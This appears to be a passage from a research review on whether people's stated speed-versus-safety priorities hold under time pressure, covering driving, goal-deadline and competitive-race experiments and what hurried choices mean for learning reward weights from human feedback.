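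Kocher and colleagues came close to testing whether weights estimated from unhurried choices predict hurried ones. They fitted an economic model of gains and losses to each person's 24 unhurried choices, then used it to predict the same person's hurried choices. The model predicted more than 65% of these correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Working out how many of the errors were due to hurry would require knowing how well the model predicts new unhurried choices. Its predictions were more accurate for people who scored higher on a test of quick reasoning and for those who had spent less time on the unhurried choices. But all the measured traits together explained only about a tenth of the differences in how predictable people were, so a researcher couldn't use them to identify people whose priorities stay the same under time pressure.

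People also differ in how much they mind being hurried. In *Time Pressure Preferences*, Buser, van Veldhuizen and Zhong (2022) had 209 people solve number puzzles with limits of 15, 25 or 60 seconds, or no limit, and then asked how much extra pay they would need to work under time pressure. Most wanted extra pay. Their answers were related to how far they had agreed, before the experiment, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who enjoys working under time pressure". So people have some idea of how they feel about hurry, but this isn't evidence that they know how they'll trade speed for safety. The results also suggest another way hurry could affect choices, since someone who hates the countdown may pick a route just to make it stop.

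### Goals with their own deadlines

When the deadline is for reaching a goal rather than for making a decision, people can think for as long as they like. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, used a farming game in which players had two crops and could water only one each week. Each crop had to reach 180 cm by the end of its growing season. Weekly growth varied randomly around an average of 6 cm with water and 0 cm without.

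In the first experiment, 48 students played 50 rounds each. One crop always started at 90 cm and had 30 weeks to grow. The other started at 30 to 150 cm and had 10 to 50 weeks. When one crop's season ended, a new crop replaced it, so players couldn't count on having more water for the other crop later.

Across four experiments, players generally favoured the crop with the shorter deadline. In the first experiment, this tendency was clearest when the crop had little left to grow. It weakened as the remaining growth increased, and reversed slightly for crops that started 150 cm short. Such a crop needs about 25 weeks of water, so it can't realistically finish in a 10-week season.

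Ballard and colleagues compared four models of these choices. The one that fitted best gives each crop the following priority:

priority = importance × (time needed / time left) × chance of success / (1 + Γ × time left)

Urgency is the time a goal needs divided by the time left, and Γ is how strongly a person discounts goals that are further in the future. Suppose two crops are equally important and each needs 15 weeks of water, but the first has 20 weeks left and the second has 30. Both will almost certainly succeed if watered. With Γ at 0.1, the first crop gets a weight of 0.75/(1 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.25 and the second gets 0.5/(1 + 0.1 × 30) = 0.125. The player waters the first crop more often because its deadline is closer. A researcher who left out the deadlines would conclude that the first crop mattered twice as much to the player.

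Some of the changes in people's choices under time pressure are not a sensible response to urgency. In another experiment, Ballard and colleagues varied the deadline but kept the ratio of time needed to time left constant, so that only discounting, or giving less weight to later deadlines, could explain an effect of the deadline. A driver who discounts may take a risk to meet the next deadline and leave too little time for a more important one later. The model should therefore have separate terms for the actual consequences of being late and for this preference for the nearest deadline.

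*Pursuing Multiple Goals under Time Pressure* (Alister, Ballard and Herbert, 2021) added a limit on thinking time. Participants played a game in which they made a series of linked decisions about which goal to work on, and the researchers fitted several models to each person's decisions. When there was little time to think, most people seemed to use a simple rule based on the goals' deadlines and to neglect other information. The published abstract of this conference talk gives no sample size or effect size, so it's hard to say how strong the evidence is. But the experiment is unusually close to the driver's situation because it has competing goals, a sequence of decisions and limited thinking time. Unlike the route task, it has no danger to avoid.

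Hurried drivers who look only at the deadline will seem to value speed more than they said. Their choices can look like those of drivers who have weighed a real penalty for lateness, but raising the risk distinguishes the two. With an exam in 6 minutes and a lateness penalty of 0.3, the driver with a safety weight of 0.7 takes the short route 73% of the time. If the short route's extra risk doubles from 1.5 to 3 percentage points, this driver takes it only 8% of the time, while a driver who looks only at the deadline keeps taking it.

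Researchers can also measure how far people fall short of perfect planning. In *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*, Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016) worked backwards from the last decision in a game with two goals to find the best move at every point. They told their 20 participants the probability that each move would succeed, so poor moves were unlikely to come from mistaken beliefs about the odds.

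People favoured the goal in the better position more than a perfect planner would when the goals were described as reaching a score, and favoured the goal in the worse position too much when they were described as not falling below one. Choosing differently from a perfect planner is therefore not enough to show that someone is short-sighted.

### When thinking itself costs something

Instead of cutting people off after two seconds, a researcher can charge them for every second they spend. How long to think then becomes a choice as well. Dzionara and Witzig (2024), in *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs*, describe a person who picks the time t that maximizes

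p(t) × (Y − c(t))

where p(t) is the chance of a correct answer after t seconds, Y is the prize and c(t) is the cost of the time.

Suppose the prize for a correct answer is €10, each second costs 10 cents, and the chance of being right after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/20). The best time to answer is about 32 seconds, which gives an 80% chance of success. If each second costs 20 cents, the best time falls to about 18 seconds and the chance of success to 60%. The person makes more mistakes even though their priorities haven't changed.

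Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) applied the same idea to choices between lotteries. They charged people for each second and jointly estimated their risk aversion and error rate, using inconsistent choices as a measure of decision quality. According to Dzionara and Witzig, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij found no conclusive evidence that people used their time irrationally. A lower β can therefore result from deliberately saving time, which is hard to call a failure.

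Dzionara and Witzig compared plans with actions in their own experiment. Participants tried to solve a visual puzzle for a prize that shrank as time passed. In one condition they had to commit to an amount of time before starting, and in the other they decided when to stop while working. They faced both a high and a low rate of loss in each condition. The researchers had already measured how well each person did with a given amount of time, how well they thought they did, and how much they disliked uncertainty.

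People's ability and the cost of time predicted how long they took in both conditions. Overconfidence and dislike of uncertainty predicted only the times people planned in advance. In the example with the €10 prize, an overconfident person who believes the chance of success is 1 − e^(−t/10) would plan to spend 22 seconds instead of 30. Once the person starts the puzzle, the difficulty becomes obvious and the mistaken belief seems to matter less. These are correlations, and overconfidence and dislike of uncertainty could still affect how long people take while working, even though no clear link appeared.

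The priority a driver gives to speed before a drive, like a planned time, may rest on a wrong prediction. A driver who overrates their own reactions may say that speed matters a lot because they don't expect to crash, then slow down once they see the traffic. The gap between what they said and what they did would look like a change in priorities, even though it came from a change in their estimate of the danger.

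### What response times add

The time people take to choose can also help separate weak preferences from noise. Close choices usually take longer than easy ones. A driver who hesitates for ten seconds and then picks the long route probably found the two routes almost equally good.

A person can choose one option more often but prefer the other on average. Suppose a driver takes the long route on 60% of days, when it seems slightly better, by 0.1, and the short route on the other 40%, when it seems much better, by 0.3. On average, the driver then prefers the short route by 0.06. Inferring average preference from choices alone therefore requires an assumption about the noise, meaning how the comparison varies from day to day.

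Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can rule out this possibility. The only thing they need to assume about timing is, roughly, that larger differences in utility lead to faster choices. If the driver sometimes felt a strong pull towards the short route, those choices would be quick. Their condition for concluding that the long route is at least as good on average is

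F_short(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F_long(t) for every time t

where p is the share of long-route choices, and F_short(t) and F_long(t) are the shares of short- and long-route choices that the driver has completed by time t. In terms of counts, this means that at every point on the clock, the driver has completed at least as many long-route choices as short-route ones. Out of 100 choices, 60 of them long, suppose the driver made 20 long and 15 short choices within two seconds. The condition holds at that point. If the numbers were 10 and 25, it would fail, and the 60% could no longer be taken at face value.

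The condition can fail even when the driver prefers the long route, so a failure doesn't show which route the driver prefers. Estimating the two curves well also takes many repeated choices. The proof covers which route the driver prefers, but comparing that preference with a stated 70 requires knowing its size. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that, if the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal a preference between two routes the driver has never compared directly, based on how quickly the driver chose a third route over each of them.

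A two-second limit removes much of the information in response times. In Olschewski and Rieskamp's first experiment, people took a median of 3.6 seconds with the loose limit and 1.8 with the tight one. When most choices come just before the cutoff, a close choice and an easy one can take nearly the same time. People in a hurry also settle for less evidence, so a two-second response in one condition isn't comparable to a two-second response in the other. Response times are therefore most useful for improving estimates of the driver's unhurried preferences.

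Researchers can also record where people look. Jiang, Liu and colleagues combined choices between mobile phone contracts with response times and eye tracking for 30 people in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025). Their model treats a quick choice as a sign of a large difference in value, and a long look at a feature as a sign that it matters. They report that the additional data brought the model's estimates closer to people's preferences. A long look can also mean that a figure is hard to read, but eye tracking would at least show which hurried drivers never looked at the collision figures.

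### A design that can tell the changes apart

Each driver should choose between the same pairs of routes with and without the time limit. If different people made the hurried and unhurried choices, the researcher could compare group averages but couldn't see whether any one driver's weights had changed. Half of the drivers should start with the hurried block, because people speed up with practice. In Olschewski and Rieskamp's second experiment, the median unhurried choice took 5.1 seconds in the first blocks and 3.7 in the last, so a limit that is tight at the start may be comfortable by the end.

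The time limit should leave enough time to read the screen, or the experiment will mostly measure reading speed. In their second experiment, Olschewski and Rieskamp set each person's limit at the time within which that person had made the fastest quarter of their practice choices. This puts slow and fast readers under more similar pressure than a two-second limit for everyone would. Any arrival deadline should stay fixed or vary separately from the time allowed for thinking.

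The pairs need to include shortcuts that save little time for the danger they add, shortcuts that save a lot, and several in between. They also need to include a few routes that are both slower and more dangerous than the alternative. If the trip has more than one street, the danger should sometimes come early and sometimes late.

The researcher can then fit the logistic model from the route task to both conditions at once. If hurry only adds noise, the coefficients for time and risk shrink by the same factor. They might fall from 0.26 and 1.20 to 0.05 and 0.24, which leaves the exchange rate at about 4.6 minutes per percentage point. If hurry changes the weights, the exchange rate changes. The effect of a missed deadline appears as an extra term in pairs where the long route arrives late.

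Noisier choices also make the hurried exchange rate less certain, so drivers should make more hurried than unhurried choices. Otherwise, a real change in the weights may not reach significance. It's better to report the size of the change with its interval than only whether it is significant, and to fit the rule-based and short-sighted models to the same choices for comparison.

Finally, the researcher should record each time a driver misses the time limit, along with the driver and the pair of routes on the screen. A small penalty for each miss gives drivers a reason to answer, and it should be the same for every pair so that it doesn't favour either route. The researcher can then use unhurried choices to check whether the drivers who often ran out of time are more cautious than the rest. If they are, the results from the remaining drivers don't describe everyone, and the researcher should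 report the average change in weights both with and without them.

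## What people do when the faster option is less safe

Many drivers who agree that speeding isn't worth the risk still speed, at least occasionally. Goldbach, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) cite earlier research on this paradox in *The fast and the furious* and use it to explain why attitudes to speeding poorly predict who speeds.

Even the driver with a safety weight of 70 sometimes takes the short route in the original pair, and prefers a shortcut that saves a lot of time and adds little risk. So a survey in which most drivers condemn speeding and most admit to it doesn't show that anyone has misjudged their own priorities. To show that, a researcher needs to know what the same driver said and chose, and how much time and danger were at stake.

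### Fast or slow, a hundred times

Goldbach and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 47 students, in groups of eight, chose between driving fast and driving slow 100 times. A fast driver who arrived earned 2 units and a slow one earned 1, and anyone who had an accident earned nothing for that round. Fast drivers always had the higher risk of an accident, and each additional fast driver raised the risk for the whole group. The students chose fast 52% of the time.

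After the last round, the students rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Those who gave higher ratings were more likely to choose fast in any given round. The link between the ratings and each student's total number of fast rounds was weaker (p < 0.1), and it was no longer significant once the researchers took "pace of life" into account. They based this score on how quickly each student walked down a passage, copied out a consent form, filled in a questionnaire and chose between fast and slow.

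Pace of life predicted the total better than the students' ratings, but part of that may be circular, because a student who has settled on "fast" and keeps pressing the same button will also decide quickly, which raises the pace-of-life score. The ratings may be circular too, because students gave them after 100 rounds of choosing.

Choosing "fast" didn't save time, because sessions took about 45 minutes whatever people chose. "Fast" was the name of the option with more money and more risk. It paid more on average when fewer than six of the eight players chose it, and usually only about four did. A student who had worked this out might choose fast without caring any less about accidents.

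### Driving for a prize

In real traffic, by contrast, drivers can save actual minutes. In *A study on young male drivers’ performance and cognitive shifts*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 32 men in their twenties drive a 7.1-kilometre route with ten traffic lights around a Chinese university campus. On the first day they drove as they normally would. On the second day, the five fastest would each win 500 yuan. The researchers discarded one driver's data and compared the two drives of the other 31.

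The prize cut the average journey by 1.96 minutes, from 16.0 to 14.1. Most of the saving came between traffic lights, where drivers saved 1.73 minutes. Drivers who reach a red light sooner wait there longer, so they saved only about 0.14 minutes within 50 metres of the lights, which is indistinguishable from zero.

| Average per drive | Normal | With the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 16.0 | 14.1 |
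| Time between lights (minutes) | 12.2 | 10.5 |
| Time near lights (minutes) | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Times speeding up or slowing down | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| Lane changes | 8.5 | 10.2 |

Drivers also changed lanes and speed more often when they were racing for the prize. Their hardest braking was not significantly harder, and neither their heart rate nor their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose significantly. Huang and colleagues suggest that a chance to win money is less stressful than the prospect of missing a train. Slow drivers lost their chance of winning, but no one limited how long the men could think about a manoeuvre.

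The hurried drive always came second, so some of the saving may have come from knowing the route.

Although the experiment shows that drivers accept some extra manoeuvres to save time, it's also impossible to work out how much extra risk they would accept to save a minute. Saving a minute mattered a lot to a man close to the top five, but not at all to one with no hope of getting there. Nobody knows how much 1.7 extra lane changes add to the risk of a collision, and the researchers point out that traffic was light.

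All 32 men had filled in a questionnaire beforehand, along with 67 others. About 78% of the whole group thought that rushing shortens a journey with many traffic lights. 72% thought it saved time between the lights, and 37% thought it saved time near them. (The abstract reports that 78% believed in both savings, which doesn't fit these figures.) Most drivers seem to have had a fair idea of where rushing would save time, though Huang and colleagues treat their beliefs as a misconception to correct.

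These answers are beliefs about what rushing achieves, and a driver can hold them regardless of how much importance he gives to safety. The questionnaire also asked whether rushing affects road safety, but the researchers didn't check whether the men who saw less danger in it drove more aggressively. When the researchers told everyone the results, most said they would rush less in future. Nobody drove the route again, so there's no way to know whether they did.

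Drivers may also give up something other than safety to save time. In *The influence of multiple goals on driving behavior*, Dogan, Steg and Delhomme (2011) put drivers in a simulator with a fuel meter on the dashboard. They asked one group to save fuel and the other to save both fuel and time, and assumed that everyone also wanted to drive safely. Both groups put safety first when they dealt with other road users or a traffic light, but the group also asked to save time did worse at saving fuel.

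Either a high safety weight or a fixed limit on risk would explain this. The researchers assigned the goals instead of asking drivers for their own priorities, and they compared drivers who had the time goal with different drivers who did not. The result still suggests a possible problem with tasks that have more than two goals. If hurried drivers can give up fuel, comfort or scenery, their safety weight may look stable only because they gave up one of those first.

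### A few seconds before a crash

Some simulator studies measure what drivers do when they can't avoid a crash and have almost no time to think. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* (Wang, Miller and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 31 students drove toward a bus and a truck in the oncoming lane. When the two vehicles were two seconds away, the rear one pulled out in front of the student. The researchers counted a response as utilitarian if it spared the bus, which was likely to have more people on board.

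The bus and truck came into view 4, 5 or 7 seconds before the students would reach them. The share of utilitarian responses was 44% with 4 seconds, 74% with 5 and 61% with 7. The drop between 5 and 7 seconds doesn't fit the idea that more time simply helps people do what they think is right.

The direction of the swerve explains much of the pattern.

| Time in view | Sparing the bus by going right | Sparing the bus by going left |
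|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% | 23% |
| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% |

Students swerved right about twice as often as left. In the United States, where the study took place, swerving right takes a driver away from oncoming traffic. A researcher who used only the first layout would have concluded that most people choose to save the bus, while the second layout alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. The same problem could arise in a task about speed and safety if the safer route were always on the right of the screen.

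Wang and colleagues describe their study as a comparison of preferred and actual actions, but they never asked the students what they would prefer to do. The students also couldn't choose between speed and safety, because the car drove at a constant 35 miles per hour and the brake and accelerator didn't work. Everyone had the same two seconds to respond once the vehicle pulled out, so the extra seconds only gave more time to look at the scene beforehand.

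In a study by Pradhan and colleagues, 69% of survey answers were utilitarian, compared with 44% of responses in a simulator. Even if the same people did both, anywhere from 25% to 88% of them could have acted differently from their answer, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure how often people fail to act on their principles. At the low end, a quarter of people said they would make the utilitarian choice and spare the bus but didn't, and everyone else was consistent. At the high end, most people who gave the utilitarian answer acted against it, and everyone else made the utilitarian choice in the simulator despite having answered otherwise. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require comparing each person's answer with what they did.

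A yellow light is a more ordinary dilemma, and it does set speed against safety. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car as the light ahead turned yellow. Stopping would make them late, and they would be fined. Accelerating would avoid that fine but risk a $500 ticket if the light turned red. Each person answered some questions with an 8-second limit and some with no limit. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%, though some versions of the question didn't include it.

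Most people chose to stop in every condition, timed or untimed, even when the chance of a red light was only 5% and accelerating was the better bet. But Kwon and colleagues don't report a separate test of the time limit's effect, and practice could have hidden an effect because the timed questions always came first. Eight seconds is also a generous limit for choosing between two actions. The researchers were mainly interested in whether robots could predict these choices, and they didn't ask people how much they cared about being on time or avoiding a ticket.

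Their explanation for the caution does matter for fitted weights. They used a model called cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are. For bad outcomes, a probability p has the influence of

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

When δ is 1, the probability is unchanged. With a δ of 0.7, chosen here for illustration, the long route's 0.5% risk of a collision feels like 2.4% and the short route's 2% feels like 6.0%. Taking the long route then seems to reduce the risk by 3.6 percentage points instead of 1.5. A driver with this δ and a safety weight of 70 would choose between these routes like someone with a δ of 1 and a weight of 85.

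Adding a percentage point of risk to both routes can reveal this distortion. The addition makes no difference if the driver uses a plain weighted sum. With the distortion, the gap in felt risk between the two routes shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.9, so the driver takes the short route more often. The prospect-theory model predicted people's choices better than the ordinary noisy-choice model when the chance of a red light was 5%, and about equally well when it was 95%.

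### The car people want and the way they drive

People can also show what they want by rating a car that drives for them. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared how 15 students drove, how they thought they drove and how they wanted to be driven. The students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four situations from the course. They experienced each situation in an aggressive style, a defensive style, another student's style and their own.

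The researchers did not tell the students that one of the four driving styles was their own. They changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles in the steering to make the students' own driving harder to recognise. After each ride, the students rated how much they would like the car to drive that way every day and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers separately scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at intersections.

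On average, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, although they usually thought they were choosing their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly (0.86) with that of the style they believed was theirs, but the style they believed was theirs correlated only 0.40 with how they had actually driven. Depending on the situation, 46% to 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving.

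A student might follow the car in front closely, believe they keep a safe distance, and want to ride in a car that keeps one. If that student gives safety 70 points out of 100, the score may reflect the kind of car they want to ride in but be a poor guide to how they drive.

The 0.86 correlation may exaggerate how much people's image of their own driving determines what they want. The students gave both ratings for the same ride in the same interview, and someone who thinks they drive well might say of any ride they enjoyed that it was like their own driving. Asking the students to describe their driving before they rode in the car would have been better. Both correlations also pool about 60 data points from only 15 people.

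The students' own driving style differed clearly from the style they preferred in only two of the four situations. In one of the others, a slow car forced a lane change, and several students had left more room than the "defensive" car did. They still preferred the defensive car, so by this measure they wanted a less careful driver than themselves. One student complained that a ride left more room than they would have, but the ride was their own driving.

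People may also have good reasons to want a gentler ride as passengers than they choose as drivers. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control. When a driver brakes late, only the driver knows in advance when the braking will start. Preferring a gentler ride as a passenger therefore doesn't prove that someone's own driving goes against their priorities.

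Later studies have also found that people don't simply want a copy of their own driving. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator that moves with the car, unlike Basu and colleagues'. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 experienced four driving styles, including an imitation of their own, on rural roads in two kinds of weather. They tended to prefer a more passive style, and the researchers couldn't confirm that people prefer to be driven as they drive themselves. The study mainly examined how a car takes curves and positions itself in its lane, so it provides little evidence about how much time people would give up for safety.

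*MAVERIC* (2023) describes a system that learns a person's driving style and then adjusts it. It reports that people often don't prefer a car that drives the way they do. People who described themselves as fast drivers may have wanted a more aggressive car. This suggests that how people describe their driving can help predict what they want from a car, even when the description doesn't match how they drive.

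Basu and colleagues did not put participants under time pressure, so their results describe passengers who are not in a hurry. Someone on the way to an exam might prefer a car that drives aggressively.

### A race against a rival

Competition gives people another reason to hurry, because the value of speed depends on how fast the other side is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people acted as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

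A player's risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only winners and players who tied faced this risk. If the setback happened, they lost everything they had earned in the race.

These rules give even a cautious player a reason to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for one round, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 units, because one unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 6.7%. A player whose rival always chooses Unsafe can expect about 27 units by doing the same, but only about 5 by always choosing Safe. A player who wants the money should therefore take some risks and respond to what the rival does, whatever they think about safety in general.

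Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that this choice would be related to how people played in the race. They found no significant relationship among the 338 people in their main analysis. If anything, people who picked riskier gambles chose Unsafe slightly less often.

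Participants revealed their attitude to risk through a single paid choice among six gambles and never said how much speed or safety mattered to them, so the study didn't test stated priorities. It's also a weak test of whether attitudes to risk matter, because one such choice is a noisy measure. But it suggests that researchers can't assume caution measured in one task will carry over to another that involves a rival.

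Their other main prediction failed too. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. In a group added later, with a maximum of 10%, the share was 64%. (One figure caption in the preprint gives the opposite direction, but the averages are clear.)

The rival's previous move was a better predictor. In the simplest model that includes the previous round, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 70% of the time. The effect was less certain in a model that gave each pair its own general tendency to play unsafely, where it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) for players who had just chosen Safe themselves. One explanation could be that some pairs contained two people who both liked taking risks.

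The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker. In the simplest model, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though not significantly so at the 5% level. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe only in a more detailed model, and only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. There, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57% (p = 0.048). This result is no longer significant when the model leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

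Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect. Every player had two minutes per decision, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people have less time to think. The pressure came from the rival, because a slow move was a bigger disadvantage for a player who had fallen behind.

### Late for a talk

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, a classic 1973 experiment on hurry and good intentions, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway who seemed to need help. Of the students who had been told they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late.

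The groups were small, and the late group had only ten students, so 10% means one person. The students had earlier answered questionnaires about what religion meant to them, and their answers didn't predict who would stop. But those answers described a general outlook, and no student had said how late they would be willing to arrive to help a stranger.

Half of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured man. They helped more often than the rest, 53% compared with 29%, but Darley and Batson concluded that the topic made no significant difference. In 1975, Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data and argued that they supported an effect. With 40 people, a difference of 24 percentage points can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

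The students had a deadline for arriving, rather than a limit on how long they could think. Stopping meant letting down the person waiting for them, so a late student could walk past the man in the doorway without caring any less about him.

### What each study can show

None of these studies does all five things needed to test whether stated priorities predict behaviour under time pressure: ask people for their priorities first, make the faster option more dangerous, follow a sequence of moves, vary how long people have to think, and compare each person's stated priorities with their actions.

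| Study | Priorities stated first | Speed against danger | Sequence of moves | Time pressure | Words compared with actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldbach and colleagues | No, attitude to risk asked afterwards | Yes, in money only | No, separate choices | None | Yes, across people |
| Huang and colleagues | No, only beliefs about rushing | Yes | Yes | Prize for speed | No |
| Dogan, Steg and Delhomme | No, goals assigned | Yes | Yes | Time goal for one group | No |
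| Wang and colleagues | No | No | No, one swerve | Time to view the scene varied | No |
| Kwon and colleagues | No | Yes, hypothetical | No, one choice | 8 seconds or no limit | No |
| Basu and colleagues | No, own style judged afterwards | Yes, as driving style | Yes | None | Yes, within each person |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | No, a gamble instead | Yes | Yes | A rival, with 2 minutes per move for all | No, gamble compared with play |
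| Darley and Batson | No, only religious outlook | No, speed against helping | No, one encounter | Arrival deadline varied | Yes, across people |

The first column has the fewest entries, although it would be the easiest to fill. Huang and colleagues, for example, could have used their questionnaire to ask the men how many minutes they would give up to avoid a given risk. Only Kwon and colleagues clearly varied how long people had to decide, and they used a single imaginary choice. Kim and colleagues did not measure stated priorities or vary the time limit in their road-crossing game.

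The technology race may be the easiest of these tasks to turn into a complete test. Before the first round, players could say how much extra risk they would accept for an extra half-step. Each would then race twice, in random order, once with two minutes per move and once with a few seconds. It would be better to replace the human rival with a competitor that follows a fixed schedule players see in advance. Each step would then have the same value in both races, so a difference in that value could not explain a change in play.

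## What the gap means for learning values from human feedback

A self-driving car could learn what its owner wants from routes the owner chose in a hurry. Suppose the owner is the driver with a safety weight of 0.7 and a speed weight of 0.3, whose choice consistency (β) falls from 10 to 2 under a two-second limit. Under that limit, this driver takes the short route in the original pair 40% of the time. The car's software doesn't account for the limit, so it sets β to 10 and calculates the weights that would produce that 40% share.

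As in the earlier comparison of noise with changed weights, the software arrives at weights of 0.54 for safety and 0.46 for speed.

The car then faces a new choice, in which the short route saves 3 minutes and adds 1.2 percentage points of risk. On the scaled ranges, the short route gains 0.5 on time and loses 0.4 on risk.

| Weights | Gain from time | Loss from risk | Short route's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
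| The driver's own (0.7 and 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.28 | −0.13 |
| The learned ones (0.54 and 0.46) | 0.23 | 0.216 | +0.014 |

The car takes the short route every time, because its software picks whichever route it scores higher. The short route scores lower under the driver's own weights. The driver would take it 21% of the time at leisure and 44% of the time in a hurry, so the car is more reckless than the driver is even in a hurry.

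More choices between the original two routes would only narrow the software's estimate around 0.54, but a better guess at β would bring it closer to the correct safety weight of 0.7. Assuming a β of 5 gives 0.58, 3 gives 0.63, and 2 gives 0.7. Assuming a β of 1 gives 0.9, so a wrong β can also make a driver look more cautious than they are.

Varied routes also help. If the software also learns from equal numbers of choices involving the poor shortcut and the good one, it estimates a safety weight of about 0.6 and gets the new choice right. It would still accept a percentage point of risk to save about 3 minutes, whereas the driver would want to save 4.7. But the software could now detect the error, because it predicts that the driver will take the good shortcut 89% of the time and the driver takes it only 55%.

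Many reward models avoid this error because their weights don't have to sum to 1. Given enough varied pairs, such a model would learn 0.6 for speed and 1.4 for safety. These weights have the right ratio, though both are smaller than the model would learn from unhurried choices. But the ratio is right only if hurry makes the driver equally careless about both goals. If the driver reads the travel times but skips the collision figures, the ratio will be wrong too.

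### How much a wrong model of the person matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one alarming and one reassuring result on this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The alarming result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose goals the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error in the estimated weights more than half the largest possible. However, this person has to deviate from the assumed model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

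The reassuring result is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the person's choices respond to their goals. The limit holds only if an option that starts to lose appeal as a goal becomes more important never regains it as the goal's importance keeps rising. The driver's choice rule meets this condition, and the estimates above accordingly move steadily from 0.54 to 0.7 as the assumed β approaches 2.

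Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game that involved landing a spacecraft. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. A learning algorithm that assumed near-perfect piloting produced inaccurate estimates of where the players were trying to land, and the error shrank as its model of the players came closer to how they actually flew.

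The proof assumes that the data identify a single set of weights. Choices between the original two routes identify one only if the learner fixes β in advance and makes the weights sum to 1. A learner that also has to estimate β needs choices among more varied routes before the reassuring result can apply.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that people's mistakes can even help a learner. Each simulated person departed from perfect choice in one of eight ways, including random noise, optimism and short-sightedness. Seven of the eight could make behaviour more informative than perfect choice, as long as the learner had correct information about the type and strength of the departure.

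The driver example shows why. With perfect consistency, drivers with safety weights of 0.55 and 0.95 would be indistinguishable, because both would always take the long route in the original pair. At a β of 10, the first takes the short route 38% of the time and the second only 1%. Too much noise makes the drivers harder to tell apart again. At a β of 2, the shares are 48% and 29%.

In one of the simulations, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four sets of goals the driver had. A driver who planned 7 steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner discovered almost nothing. The learner gained about half the information it needed when the driver planned only 3 steps ahead, because a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed would leave the road to overtake, which revealed the goal.

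This advantage depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat every departure from rational choice as random noise with a β of 10, its conclusions could be less accurate than its guess before seeing any behaviour. The learner often did better when it assumed the right kind of departure, even if it got the strength wrong. For hurried drivers, this suggests that knowing whether someone is careless, short-sighted or following a simple rule could matter more than measuring each tendency exactly. However, the evidence comes entirely from simulations, and real people may combine several kinds of departure.

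*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on people's feedback when speed and safety conflict. Participants watched pairs of videos of a self-driving car. In each pair, one video showed faster driving that could go badly wrong if the car executed it poorly, and the other showed slower driving with more room for error. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched neither.

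People who had seen the crash preferred the safer driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have the safer preferences about two times in three. The third group didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis covers only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because many failed the attention checks. It uses only the answers in which people reported extremely high confidence.

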